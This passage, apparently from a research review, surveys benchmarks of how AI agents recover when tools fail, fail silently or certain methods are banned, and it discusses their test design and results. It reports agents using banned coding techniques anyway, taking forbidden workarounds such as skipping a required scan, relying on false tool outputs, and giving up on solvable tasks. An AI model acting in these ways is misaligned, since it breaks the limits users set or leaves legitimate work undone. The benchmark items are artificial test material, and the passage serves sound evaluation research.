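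The closest published test to this third condition is a version in which Singh and colleagues tell the agent what has changed, although the changes are to its working environment rather than its list of tools. ToolMaze, PlanBench-XL and *Hell or High Water* do not appear to include the condition. One version of ToolMaze warns the agent that tools may fail and outlines ways to recover, but doesn't identify the missing tool. Liu and colleagues don't tell the agent which tools they have blocked, and the agents in *Hell or High Water* learn of a failure from the error message.

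PlanBench-XL compares a version in which only the shortest route remains with one in which only the longest remains. A lower score with the longest route suggests that its length is a problem. But an agent that starts on the shortest route may never have to switch in the first version, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of route length from the effect of having to switch.

Another option is a baseline task that is as long as the backup route. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) controls length and difficulty separately. Its agents fill gaps in a plan, such as a course timetable. The task gets longer with more gaps, and harder with more options that fit a gap but conflict with the rest of the plan. None of the tools fail, but a designer could use the same method to match the two conditions more closely.

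### Whether the agent could detect a silent failure

A test with a silent failure is fair only if the agent can discover the error. In the currency task, the agent can notice that 88.89 euros is wrong because it conflicts with a search result that gives a rate of 0.90 euros per dollar. If the conversion service instead returns 71.50 because it uses yesterday's rate, the agent can't tell which source is wrong by finding a slightly different rate on another website.

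*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into a rule for simulated customer service tasks. It includes a fault only if some permitted sequence of actions would show the agent contradictory evidence before it first uses the false information. The evidence must concern the same item, come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty reply, and be enough to contradict that reply. For example, a difference between the price on an old order and the current catalogue price isn't enough, because the two need not match.

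Even when the evidence is available, the agent may not look for it. In one fault they tested, an airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves the record unchanged. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In all 29 of its runs, GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged record before it first used any information about the change, and it relied on the false report in only one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged record in its 30 runs and relied on the false report every time.

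Across all five models, agents relied on the false report in 101 runs. In 17 of these, they had already seen the evidence contradicting it. In the other 84, they hadn't checked in time; they saw the evidence afterward in 27 and never saw it in 57. Failing to check in time is a different weakness from relying on a report despite evidence against it, and may need a different remedy.

The interface also affected how often agents checked the reservation. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read it again, the number of runs in which they did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115. A tester comparing models therefore has to keep such cues the same for each model.

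### Whether stopping counts as success

Counting only completed tasks gives an agent no credit for stopping when a task can no longer be completed. Chen and colleagues had this problem with the benchmarks they adapted. They used impossible tasks in training but left them out of their main scores, and they did not add a reward for stopping because it could teach agents to give up too soon.

In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues count it as a success when an agent correctly stops on an impossible task. Of the 400 tasks, 100 have no alternative route, so a permanent fault makes them impossible. An agent that always gave up at the first error could therefore score up to 25% on permanent faults without finding a backup route. When given no warning, at least four of the nine models scored below 25% on permanent faults that produced error messages.

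Combining solvable and impossible tasks in one score hides whether an agent gives up at the right times. A clearer report would separately give the share of impossible tasks on which the agent stopped correctly and the share of solvable tasks on which it stopped too soon. An agent that always gives up would get 100% on both measures, and one that never gives up would get 0%.

### Whether the limit is an obstacle or a prohibition

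The designer also has to decide which workarounds are acceptable. In an example from *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), an agent has to scan a file and check authorization before uploading it. If the scanning service fails, the agent can use another scanner or upload the file without an equivalent check. Both workarounds upload the file, but only the first keeps the protection the original process required.

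A checker that looks only for the uploaded file would score both runs as successes. The designer should write down the conditions every route has to meet and check that the surviving route meets them. If the only remaining route skips the scan, the task has no permitted solution and the agent should stop. The agent also needs enough information to recognize the limit, such as the instruction "Do not upload files without a scan." The message "The scanner is offline" doesn't tell it that unscanned uploads are forbidden. If forbidden workarounds are logged separately from ordinary failures, the designer can tell whether an agent couldn't find a route or chose one it wasn't allowed to use.

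### How many runs are needed

Agents can behave differently each time they attempt a task, even when nothing goes wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task left the environment in the same state 63.3% of the time. When a tool was missing, the final state matched that of a fault-free run 39.9% of the time. The missing tool therefore accounts for a drop of about 23 points. Assuming that fault-free runs always match would overstate the drop as about 60 points.

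The same problem arises when a tester selects tasks by a single successful run. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task. If the tester keeps only the tasks it solved on the first attempt, the baseline on those tasks is 100%, but a second attempt without a fault would succeed 80% of the time. The score would fall by 20 points even if the fault had no effect. He et al. run the faulty version of a task only after the model has solved the ordinary version, and the conditional success rate in *UndoBench* also counts only tasks with a successful baseline run. A second baseline run would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

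The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. For success rates near 50%, a test needs about 175 independent runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference takes nearly 1,600 runs per condition. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 25 points for the 15-point loss from switching, and roughly 9 to 27 points for the 18-point loss from the harder route. The example therefore doesn't show which loss is larger.

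These figures assume that the runs are independent, but ten attempts at the same task provide less information than one attempt at each of ten different tasks. If half the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, 200 runs spread over 20 tasks provide only about as much information as 36 independent runs for estimating a single success rate. The margin of error on the 47% success rate then grows from about 7 percentage points to about 16. Using the same tasks in every condition removes some of this uncertainty from comparisons between conditions, because a hard task lowers the score in each one.

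Results from a small number of tasks can be much less certain than the number of runs suggests. One recovery method in *UndoBench* labeled each request so that a server could recognize a repeat. Its conditional success rate was 10.7 points higher than that of simple retrying, with 802 runs for each method. If those runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6 to 16 points. But they came from only 12 tasks, and when Sah and colleagues resampled whole tasks, the interval was 0 to 24 points. Adding tasks would have narrowed it more than repeating the same ones. Chen and colleagues likewise estimate that random variation alone can move scores by 5 to 7 points on their smallest sets, which have 50 to 114 tasks.

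Runs with no recorded result add uncertainty, and leaving them out can bias the comparison if one condition causes more crashes. Gupta instead calculates the result twice, counting the missing runs first as failures and then as successes. In one comparison with 192 planned runs per condition, one missing outcome put the estimated improvement between 9.90 and 10.42 points. In a larger experiment with 1,944 planned runs, missing outcomes left two of the three main comparisons inconclusive.

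## Tests of improvisation with everyday objects and banned methods

Testing an agent by disabling a tool requires working software and a program that checks the result. Describing a problem in words and asking for a written solution is easier, and people can attempt the same problem for comparison. Researchers have tested language models this way on household problems, escape-room games and programming exercises. A program can check a move in a game or run a piece of code, but nobody carries out the household plans, so a judge has to decide from the text whether they would work.

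### The MacGyver dataset

Tian and colleagues collected 1,683 short problems to test whether language models can put everyday objects to unusual uses. In one, a hotel guest wants to heat a leftover pizza without a microwave. The guest has foil, an iron, a hairdryer, an electric kettle and less promising items such as socks and a notepad, and the iron must not touch the pizza. The human answer was to wrap the pizza in foil and iron it. GPT-4 also suggested wrapping the pizza in foil, but it proposed heating it with steam from the kettle, which is less efficient.

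GPT-4 wrote the problems in three steps. It started with a simple problem, then added a detail that ruled out the obvious solution, such as the size or material of an object. Finally, it added objects that were unlikely to be useful. On 200 problems, the share of GPT-4's own answers that were both feasible and efficient fell from 39.1% to 34.7% after the second step and to 25.4% after the third. Adding the extra objects lowered the share more than ruling out the obvious solution did, even though they did not rule out the intended solution. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from sorting through irrelevant objects rather than from functional fixedness.

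Three people checked each problem. They judged 1,306 to be solvable, and 82% of these require using an object for something it wasn't designed for. The other 377 have no acceptable solution, and the right answer is to say so and explain why. In one example, someone wants to reheat takeaway food with only a car engine for heat. The checkers' instructions list this as unsolvable because cooking on an engine is unsafe. Some drivers do heat foil-wrapped food that way, so the label depends on how much risk the judge will accept.

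To compare people with models, Tian and colleagues gave 323 of the problems to 252 people in the UK, each of whom answered up to five. Separate evaluators then graded the answers from people and models.

| | Workable solution | Correctly called unsolvable | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 54.9% | 12.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 (average) | 58.0% | 5.0% | 63.0% |
| Claude 2 | 36.2% | 16.5% | 52.7% |
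| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 11.4% | 40.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 40.6% | 0.0% | 40.6% |

People did better than GPT-4 overall only because they recognised more of the unsolvable problems. GPT-4 was slightly better at finding workable solutions. Claude 2 recognised more unsolvable problems than people did, but it tended to give up on solvable ones.

People and GPT-4 also failed in different ways. People tended to solve a problem completely or not at all, and they often failed because they lacked a piece of knowledge. When asked to protect flowers from aphids, one person said they didn't know how to repel the insects, while GPT-4 suggested soaking crushed garlic in water. People did better on household problems, and GPT-4 did better on gardening, farming and fishing. The scores therefore partly reflect the solver's knowledge of a subject, as well as any skill at improvising.

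GPT-4's answers more often fell in between, with inefficient or partly wrong plans. Tian and colleagues examined 200 of its infeasible answers and found that in 42.4% of the errors, it used an object in a way that couldn't work, such as stapling duct tape to broken glasses. Another 17.7% were steps that didn't serve the goal, such as cutting a comforter into pieces to save space when packing. It used objects that weren't available in 16.9% of the errors and ignored a stated limit in 9.5%.

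These models date from 2023, and later uses of the dataset are hard to compare with the original scores. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) used 300 of the problems but excluded the unsolvable ones, where people had the advantage. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 of the problems to GPT-4.1-mini and had GPT-5.2 grade the answers, which averaged 3.44 out of 5 for feasibility. Instructing the model to list each object's parts and properties before answering raised that average only to 3.52, and the answers scored lower on creativity.

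### EscapeBench

In MacGyver, the solver gives a single plan and never learns whether a step has failed. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses text-based escape-room games, where an agent can try something and read the result. Its 36 game settings consist of 12 scenarios in three versions each. The versions of a scenario have the same solution but differ in how clearly they describe objects and how much feedback they give after a wrong action.

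The agent can move between rooms, click on an object, type text such as a code, apply a tool to an object, or combine two tools into a new one. Qian and colleagues consider the last two actions the most creative, because the games require uses and combinations that are unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

In one puzzle, the agent has to pry open a lid with a wooden stick. It first has to find the stick and put it in its bag. A stick is usually for walking or poking, so its name doesn't suggest a lever. The agent has to notice that the wood is hard, infer that it could lift the lid, and use the stick on the lid. The two may be in different rooms, so the agent may also have to remember one when it finds the other.

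An agent that goes 50 actions without completing a key step or collecting a tool gets a hint. Every agent therefore finishes the game eventually, and the main measures are how many hints and actions it needed. The best possible solution takes 108 actions on average.

| | Progress before the first hint | Hints | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 59.7% | 4.3 | 258 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 9.0 | 690 |
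| GPT-4o | 24.8% | 10.3 | 724 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 25.9 | 1,543 |
| GPT-4o with EscapeAgent | 47.0% | 5.0 | 453 |

On average across all models, agents made only about 15% of the possible progress before their first hint. Each hint follows 50 unproductive actions, so roughly 500 of GPT-4o's 724 actions made no progress.

EscapeAgent, in the last row, is Qian and colleagues' own harness. One part keeps a list of unsolved tasks and the actions that have already failed on each. Another proposes uses for the available tools whenever the agent finds a new task or tool. In the stick puzzle, the lid would stay on the list, and picking up the stick would prompt the agent to consider using it on the lid.

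With EscapeAgent, GPT-4o needed about as many hints as a person, but still far more actions. Better memory may explain part of the gain. The ordinary agent remembers only its last ten steps, so it can forget a lid it saw twenty steps earlier, while EscapeAgent's task list keeps a record of it. The benefit varied by model. Yi-1.5-34B needed 24.0 hints without EscapeAgent and 22.6 with it.

EscapeBench needs no judge because the game's rules determine whether an action works. But the game accepts only solutions that its designers entered, so an agent that tries to pry open a lid with a hard object they didn't anticipate may fail even if the idea is good. An agent can also succeed without any insight by trying every tool on every object, although the number of actions would reveal this. The overall score includes puzzles that require typing a code, which needed among the most hints per puzzle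 and have little to do with using objects in new ways.

### Constraints revealed one at a time

An agent may also learn of a constraint only when its plan violates it. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdaPlanBench* with 307 household problems from the MacGyver dataset. They removed the lists of available objects, leaving only a request such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. They then had several language models plan solutions, and turned the tools in those plans into constraints. If a plan used an iron, one constraint might be that there is no iron at home, and another that the user is worried about tools that generate high heat. The models planned again under these constraints, and their new plans contained more tools to rule out.

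At the middle level of difficulty, each task has about 20 constraints from the world and 22 from the user. Some, such as a missing iron, are obstacles, while others, such as the user's worry about heat, work more like prohibitions. The agent sees no constraints until it writes a plan, and then it sees only the ones the plan violates. If it suggests ironing the suit, it learns that there is no iron and that the user doesn't want high heat. If it then suggests a hairdryer, it may violate the heat constraint again and also discover that the hairdryer is missing.

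The exchange ends when a plan violates nothing, when the agent runs out of turns, or when it goes two turns in a row without violating a new constraint, which probably means it is repeating plans already ruled out. Language models check for violations, and three of them also grade each plan from 1 to 5 on whether the tools would be available in a household, whether they would have the intended effect, whether the plan would achieve the goal, and whether it is safe. To count as a success, the final plan must obey every constraint and average at least 4 on each criterion.

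| Model | Plan obeys every constraint | Plan also passes the quality check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4% | 14.4% |

The models found it much easier to obey the constraints than to find a plan that obeyed them and also worked. Gemini-3.1-Pro ended with a permitted plan more often than GPT-5 did, but its permitted plans usually failed the quality check. A vague plan may pass the constraint check because it names few tools. For example, an agent asked to get the wrinkles out of a suit could suggest hanging it up and waiting, which would violate almost no constraints but might not remove the wrinkles.

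This could also help explain why the models that violated more constraints per turn tended to have higher final scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models explored a wider range of plans. The models may also have written more detailed plans, which name more tools and so contain more items that could be counted as violations.

When Liu and colleagues roughly doubled the number of constraints, and then doubled it again, models found fewer permitted plans and fewer successful ones. The researchers kept the original MacGyver solutions to help keep the tasks solvable, so the decline should mostly reflect harder planning. Plan quality also declined from turn to turn within a run, but this is weaker evidence that accumulating constraints make an agent plan worse, because a run ends as soon as the agent finds a permitted plan and later turns therefore contain a growing share of hard tasks.

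Forgetting explains only a little of the difficulty. When Liu and colleagues repeated all the revealed constraints at every turn, agents found permitted plans more often, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models in this test. A reminder not to use an iron or high heat helps the agent avoid both, but doesn't help it find another way to remove wrinkles. Consistent with this, plans from the ten models averaged 4.7 for the availability of tools but only 3.7 for achieving the goal.

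Telling agents which quality grades were too low raised success by about 10 points but also led them to break constraints they had previously obeyed. The share of permitted plans fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 points for two open ones. Agents appeared to fix the latest complaint while neglecting earlier ones.

Agents found the user's constraints harder to satisfy than the world's, even when Liu and colleagues tested the two separately. A missing iron removes one tool, while an objection to high heat can rule out the iron, the hairdryer and the kettle together. In the test, agents can learn of these objections by proposing a plan that violates them, which is harmless because the plan isn't carried out. An agent that acted before asking would learn of an objection only after doing what the user didn't want.

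### Solving a coding problem without the usual technique

In programming, a similar test doesn't need a judge to decide whether a solution works, because the tester can run the code. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced denial prompting, in which a model solves a problem and then has to solve it again without a technique it just used. The 199 problems came from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and all had the site's easiest difficulty rating.

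GPT-4 wrote a program for each problem and identified the techniques in it, such as a loop that repeats a step. One technique was chosen at random and banned, and GPT-4 was asked for a new program. This was repeated up to five times, with another ban added each time. The models under test receive the finished lists of bans, so they all face the same constraints, but a ban may remove a technique that a particular model would never have used.

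*CreativityPrism* (2025), which reuses the dataset, gives an example that bans "for" loops first, then "if" statements, then "while" loops. The problem is to pair up a list of numbers as the coordinates of points so that the shortest route through all the points, moving only horizontally and vertically, is as short as possible. With the numbers 1, 5, 10 and 15, the best points are (1, 10) and (5, 15), and the route has length 4 + 5 = 9. The trick is to sort the numbers and use the smaller half for one coordinate and the larger half for the other. The bans make the program awkward to write, for instance when it has to handle several lists in a row, but the trick still works, so the solver doesn't need a new idea about the problem.

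Lu and colleagues' main measure, NeoGauge, gives each program a score:

NeoGauge = correct (1 or 0) × obeys the bans (1 or 0) × share of its techniques that no human solution used

The comparison uses 30 human solutions to each problem. A correct program that obeys the bans and uses three techniques, one of which appears in none of the human solutions, scores 1/3. If all three techniques appear in human solutions, it scores 0. For resourcefulness, the first two factors are therefore more useful than the full score, since an agent that gets around a ban with a well-known method has still found another way. These are GPT-4's results:

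| Bans | Passes the tests | Obeys the bans | Does both | NeoGauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 100% | 16% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 12% | 75% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 7% | 46% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 33% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2% | 26% | 0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 2% | 14% | 0% | 0.0% |

Banning one technique halved the share of GPT-4's programs that were both correct and permitted, partly because GPT-4 sometimes used the banned technique anyway. With one ban, roughly 30% of the programs that passed the tests broke it, and with two bans about half contained a violation. A tester who only ran the code would have counted these programs as successes.

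Three features of the test make the decline hard to interpret. GPT-4 solved only 16% of the problems without any bans, so its score had little room to fall. The procedure adds bans without first checking that a correct program is still possible, so some later versions may be impossible to solve. GPT-4 also identifies which techniques each program uses. In a pilot study it found 94% of those a human programmer found, so it will sometimes miss a violation.

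Lu and colleagues conclude that people were better than the models at writing correct programs with up to two techniques banned. But the people had written their programs for the original problems, without knowing about the bans. Their solutions were varied enough that some avoided the banned techniques by chance, so the comparison doesn't measure how well people would do if told to avoid them.

*CreativeBench* (2026) chooses its bans more deliberately, using a model to identify a solution's core techniques and rank them by importance. The model then proposes six or seven constraints that block these techniques one after another while keeping the task solvable, each with a suggestion for checking it. In the coordinates problem, such a method could ban sorting. This would target the main idea more closely than a ban on loops, although a solver could still write a sorting routine by hand.

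Newer models have also taken the original test, which *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) included among 67 text datasets run on 83 models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 led the overall ranking, while Kimi K2.5 came first in the problem-solving group. These rankings combine scores measured relative to the other models, so they don't show whether the best model can now write correct programs under four bans, where GPT-4 wrote none.

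### Judging plans that nobody carries out

A plan that sounds sensible can still fail because of a physical detail. CreativityBench tests for this by asking a model to choose both an object and the part of it that will do the job, such as the rigid, sharp tip of a key for opening a sealed box. Qian and colleagues found that, across ten models, answers named the right object 51% of the time but both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. Graders who check only the object would therefore accept many answers that miss why it should work.

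The answer key may explain part of the gap, because it accepts only one object and one part. GPT-5.2 generated the tasks and answers, and a language model checked that no other part or object was better. A slightly worse alternative that would still open the box counts as wrong. GPT-5.2 matched the key only 18% of the time, perhaps because the tasks are hard even for the model that wrote them, or because the choice of a single answer is somewhat arbitrary. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a version with images. An earlier pilot on MacGyver problems had suggested that models may propose plausible uses for a part without checking that it has the necessary properties.

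Human judges have trouble grading written plans too. In the MacGyver comparison, the three people who graded each answer had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about whether a solution was efficient. Tian and colleagues think this was partly because a judge who doesn't know the best solution may give full marks to a worse one, so they used the lower grade when judges disagreed about efficiency. Simple automatic methods can't replace human judges, as scores based on similarity to a reference answer barely correlated with human grades (0.07 to 0.12). An unusual but workable solution may share few words with the reference.

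Language models make cheaper judges, but some are more lenient than others. Beaty and colleagues used three and found that GPT-4.1-mini was much more lenient than Gemini-3-Flash. Correcting for this hardly changed the ranking of the 83 models. But leniency could matter much more when a test has a fixed pass mark, as AdaPlanBench does. Gemini-3.1-Pro's plans averaged 4.06 for achieving the goal, just above the pass mark of 4, so slightly stricter or more lenient judges could change its success rate considerably. Liu and colleagues report that human graders largely agreed with their model judges, which reduces this concern. But the human graders also read the plans rather than trying them, so they could have missed the same physical problems as the models.

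A later model may also have seen published problems in training. Tian and colleagues released their problems along with about 4,100 graded answers, and EscapeBench draws on existing online games. Lu and colleagues chose recent Codeforces problems to reduce this risk, but they warn that later models may have trained on them. Their method partly addresses this, because a tester can add new bans to an old problem to make the published solutions less useful. For the household problems, a tester could change a property of an object so that the remembered solution no longer works, then try the new solution with the real objects before using the problem.

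## Experiments that disable a tool and leave another route

Unlike the household plans, tasks with software tools let a program run each step, disable a tool partway through and compare the final answer with the correct one. Three benchmarks do this while keeping another route to the answer open. *Hell or High Water* disables one function with a clear error message. PlanBench-XL requires longer chains of tools and includes silent failures. ToolMaze combines four types of fault with four types of task, making it easier to see which combinations cause problems.

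### Two routes from one database query

Wang and colleagues built their tasks from Spider, a collection of questions in English, each paired with a database query that answers it. They kept only queries that contain a smaller query, like the one about the salaries of everyone who reports to Shelley.

Their software turns such a query into three functions. It makes the first by replacing the name "Shelley" with a blank, so that the function takes any manager's first name and returns the employee numbers and salaries of the people who report to that manager. The software then cuts out the smaller query and makes a function from each part. One takes a first name and returns that person's employee number, and the other takes a manager's employee number and returns the employee numbers and salaries of the people who report to them.

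An agent can therefore call the single function or use the other two in turn. A program can check its answer against the result of the original query, so the test doesn't need a judge.

After removing questions with empty or very long results, Wang and colleagues had 413 left. They more than doubled the set by swapping in other values from the same database, such as another manager's name. They used 92 questions to adjust their prompts and 830 for the test. Many of the 830 are close copies of one another, so they provide less information than 830 unrelated questions would.

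The benchmark has 4,450 functions, too many for the agent to read at once. The agent gets a search tool that returns short descriptions and another that shows a function's full documentation. The functions have names such as "function_987", so the agent can't guess what a function does from its name. The agent writes short pieces of Python code, runs them and reads the output.

In a constrained run, the harness disables the first correct function the agent tries. The error message is "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." The agent therefore knows which function failed and that trying another would help.

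| Model | All functions work | First correct function fails | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |

These models are old. The paper appeared in August 2025, and Wang and colleagues left out the latest commercial models of the time because of their cost. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting. The scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do, but the failed runs show where an agent can get stuck.

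### Why failed searches caused most of the errors

In 57% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures under a fault, and 53% of GPT-4o's, the correct function never appeared in the search results. In about another quarter, the function appeared but the agent never tried it. In the rest, the agent combined functions wrongly or gave up on a function before using it properly. The failure totals printed for the other three models don't match their accuracy scores, so their breakdowns are less reliable.

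The search tool compares the agent's wording with the functions' descriptions. An agent that searches for the salaries of a manager's staff has a good chance of finding the single function, because its description covers the whole task. But the function that turns a first name into an employee number has nothing to do with salaries. To find it, the agent has to realise that it can split the task and then search for each part.

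Poor searching also lowers an agent's score more when there is a fault. Suppose an agent's searches find each of the two routes 60% of the time, independently. Without a fault, the agent needs only one route and finds at least one in 84% of runs (1 − 0.4²). With a fault, the route it tries first stops working, so it needs both, which it finds in only 36% of runs (0.6²). Its score would fall by more than half even if it responded sensibly to every error message. The real effect is probably smaller, because the two routes have related descriptions and the agent can search again after the error.

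Wang and colleagues also ran a version without the search tool, in which the prompt listed the functions. When the list contained only the three relevant functions, disabling one lowered Qwen 2.5's score only slightly. When it contained 81, the score with one disabled fell below 40%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures rose from 211 to 510 as the list grew from 3 functions to 81, and the share in which it never tried the correct function rose from 33% to 55%. Qwen could usually use the backup route when it was easy to see, so much of its drop in score came from having to find that route among many others.

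The length of the backup route made little difference to most of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 43% of the questions when it had to use the pair of functions and 38% when it had to use the single function, while GPT-4o solved 37% and 40%. The Llama models did much better with the pair. Llama 3.1 solved 40% of the questions with the pair but only 14.5% with the single function.

The rule for disabling functions may explain this odd result. An agent may start with the pair because it didn't find the single function when it searched. Once the harness disables part of the pair, the agent needs that single function.

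Unclear questions could also have caused failures. For example, a question about election results could refer to national or regional elections. When Wang and colleagues added clarifying hints, Qwen 2.5's score rose to 71.1% without faults and 47.7% with them, while Llama 3.3's fell to 54.2% and 36.5%. Both models still lost about a third of their successes when a function failed, so ambiguity doesn't account for most of the drop.

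### Longer routes and three kinds of block

No question in *Hell or High Water* takes more than three steps. Liu and colleagues' PlanBench-XL, from June 2026, has 327 tasks set in a retail business, and each needs at least five tool calls.

In one task, the agent has the number of a delivery attempt and has to find the payment method for that purchase. No single tool connects the two. The agent can use the delivery attempt to find the shipment, and the shipment to find the order. From there it can trace the return request, the review of that return, the refund, the payment authorization and the payment method. The user mentions none of these steps, so the agent has to work out what information it needs.

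The agent has 100 turns. On each turn, it can search for tools, call one tool or give its final answer. It can search for tools that accept information it already has (such as an order number), return information it wants (such as a payment method), or do both.

The benchmark has 1,665 tools, but only 185 work properly. Each working tool has five unreliable versions, and the problem is stated in their descriptions, such as data that may be out of date. Each working tool also has three versions that appear only in the blocking experiments, where they replace it in the search results.

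| Block | Description of the replacement | Result of calling it |
|---|---|---|
| Open error | Promises the same information as the original | An error such as "endpoint unavailable" |
| Silent failure | Promises the same information as the original | An impossible value, such as a refund status of "tuna" |
| Misleading substitute | Describes a related function, such as finding an order's status instead of a refund's | A correct answer to a different question |

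An agent can avoid the misleading replacement by reading its description carefully. The other two replacements look like the original tool until the agent calls them. In the main version of the experiment, all three appear together, and every model faces the same blocked tools.

To succeed, the agent must give the correct value and get the right type of information from a working tool. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash returned the correct payment method number but failed because it had looked up the customer's default payment method, which happened to be the same as the one used for the purchase. This rule prevents an agent from succeeding by luck, although in this case the user would have received the right answer.

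Liu and colleagues first tested ten models without blocks.

| Model | Tasks solved without blocks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.1% |

The other four models, three from the Qwen3 family and Llama 3.1 8B, each solved less than 3% of the tasks. Blocking a tool could hardly lower scores that were already so low, so the blocking experiments are informative only for the stronger models.

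All four models for which Liu and colleagues report blocking results did worse as fewer routes remained. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks without blocks, about 30% when the blocks left a single route, and 11.36% when they left only the longest route. The 95% margin of error on its score without blocks is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. The true margin may be wider, though, because the tasks overlap. For example, eight of the failed runs the paper prints concern the same order.

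Some of the fall to 11.36% comes from the length of the route. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a six-step route in 53% of runs and a twelve-step route in 28%, even when there is no fault to discover. In PlanBench-XL, tasks whose shortest route had more steps were generally harder even without blocks.

### What agents did with false values

Liu and colleagues compared the three kinds of block by keeping the blocked tools the same and changing only how the replacements behaved. Silent failures led to the lowest accuracy for every model in this comparison.

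In one run with all three kinds of block, GPT-5.4 had to find the account behind a payment. It traced the purchase as far as the payment method, but the tool that should have returned the account number reported that it was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.4 switched to another tool with almost the same name, which returned "aaabbbundefined", and gave this as the account number. It had worked around the open error but accepted a silent failure that a person would probably have noticed at once.

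When a tool returned an error message, none of the four models that Liu and colleagues analysed passed that message to another tool as if it were data. When a tool failed silently and returned a false value, the models passed the value on in 42% of cases, with rates of 56% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama 3.3. One false order number can lead to several further calls that look reasonable but can't produce the right answer.

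Misleading substitutes caused little trouble, making up at most 3% of any model's calls to replacement tools. The models could usually reject a tool when its description revealed the problem, but had more difficulty when the description was fine and only the result was wrong.

Agents sometimes stuck to a plan that depended on a broken tool even when the failed call produced an explicit error. They noticed the error but still searched for tools that could use the information the call should have returned.

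### Finding a tool and choosing it

Liu and colleagues also examined where failed runs went wrong. They counted a call as progress if it produced new information needed on at least one valid route. Without blocks, in 72% of GPT-5.4's failures and 71% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made some progress, then made an unhelpful call and never made progress again.

When agents in failed runs made an unhelpful call, a search had often already returned a working tool that could have moved the task forward. This was true of 78% of unhelpful calls when no tools were blocked and 71% when some were. Agents tended to call tools from their most recent searches, but the useful tool had often appeared several searches earlier.

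Forgetting was only part of the problem. After an agent went off course in a blocked run, a useful tool reappeared in its recent search results in 53% of cases, but agents still often failed to choose it.

This differs from *Hell or High Water*, where the correct function usually never appeared in the search results. The search tools probably explain much of the difference. PlanBench-XL's search matches the type of information the agent asks for and returns every working tool that fits, unless a block has replaced it. Liu and colleagues tested the search on one-step tasks with Qwen3-8B, which had solved none of the full tasks. The correct tool appeared in the search results 92% of the time, and the model solved 86% of the one-step tasks. Better search can therefore help an agent find the right tool, but the agent still has to recognise which result is useful.

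More turns didn't help much either. In another experiment, whenever an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, it received a message to keep exploring. Even with up to five messages, most models gained less than 5 percentage points. Outside a test, nobody could give this help so reliably, because it requires knowing the answer is wrong.

With blocks in place, the models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 81% of its failures, although it had been told that every task had a solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 66% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 85% of its failures. All of these failures score zero, but someone who acts on a wrong account number may be much worse off than someone who gets no answer.

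### Four task structures and four faults

A block in PlanBench-XL can change both the type of failure and the length of the remaining route. ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues and also from June 2026, separates the two. It simulates 270 tools for jobs such as checking share prices, booking flights and controlling household devices. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped generate its 400 tasks, 100 for each of four structures.

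| Task structure | Available backup | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | None | 5.3 |
| One substitute | Another way to do one step, usually with one tool or a short sequence | 5.8 |
| Alternative sequences | A different sequence of several tools | 6.7 |
| Several branches | Alternatives at two or more points in the task | 11.0 |

An agent might be asked to find the price of Apple shares in euros. If the currency converter fails and a second converter is available, the agent only has to replace one tool with another. If it has to replace a sequence of tools, it must find other tools that work together and connect their inputs and outputs.

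Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, which are either open or silent and either temporary or permanent. Temporary faults affect only the first call. A temporary open fault might return the message "Service Temporarily Unavailable", while a permanent one might return "Tool Permanently Removed".

A language model generated the silent faults, with instructions to make them obvious to a person or an AI from the result alone. Examples include a negative price, the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, and a completed booking with no confirmation number.

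These are the success rates of four of the strongest models under the standard prompt, which doesn't mention that tools may fail:

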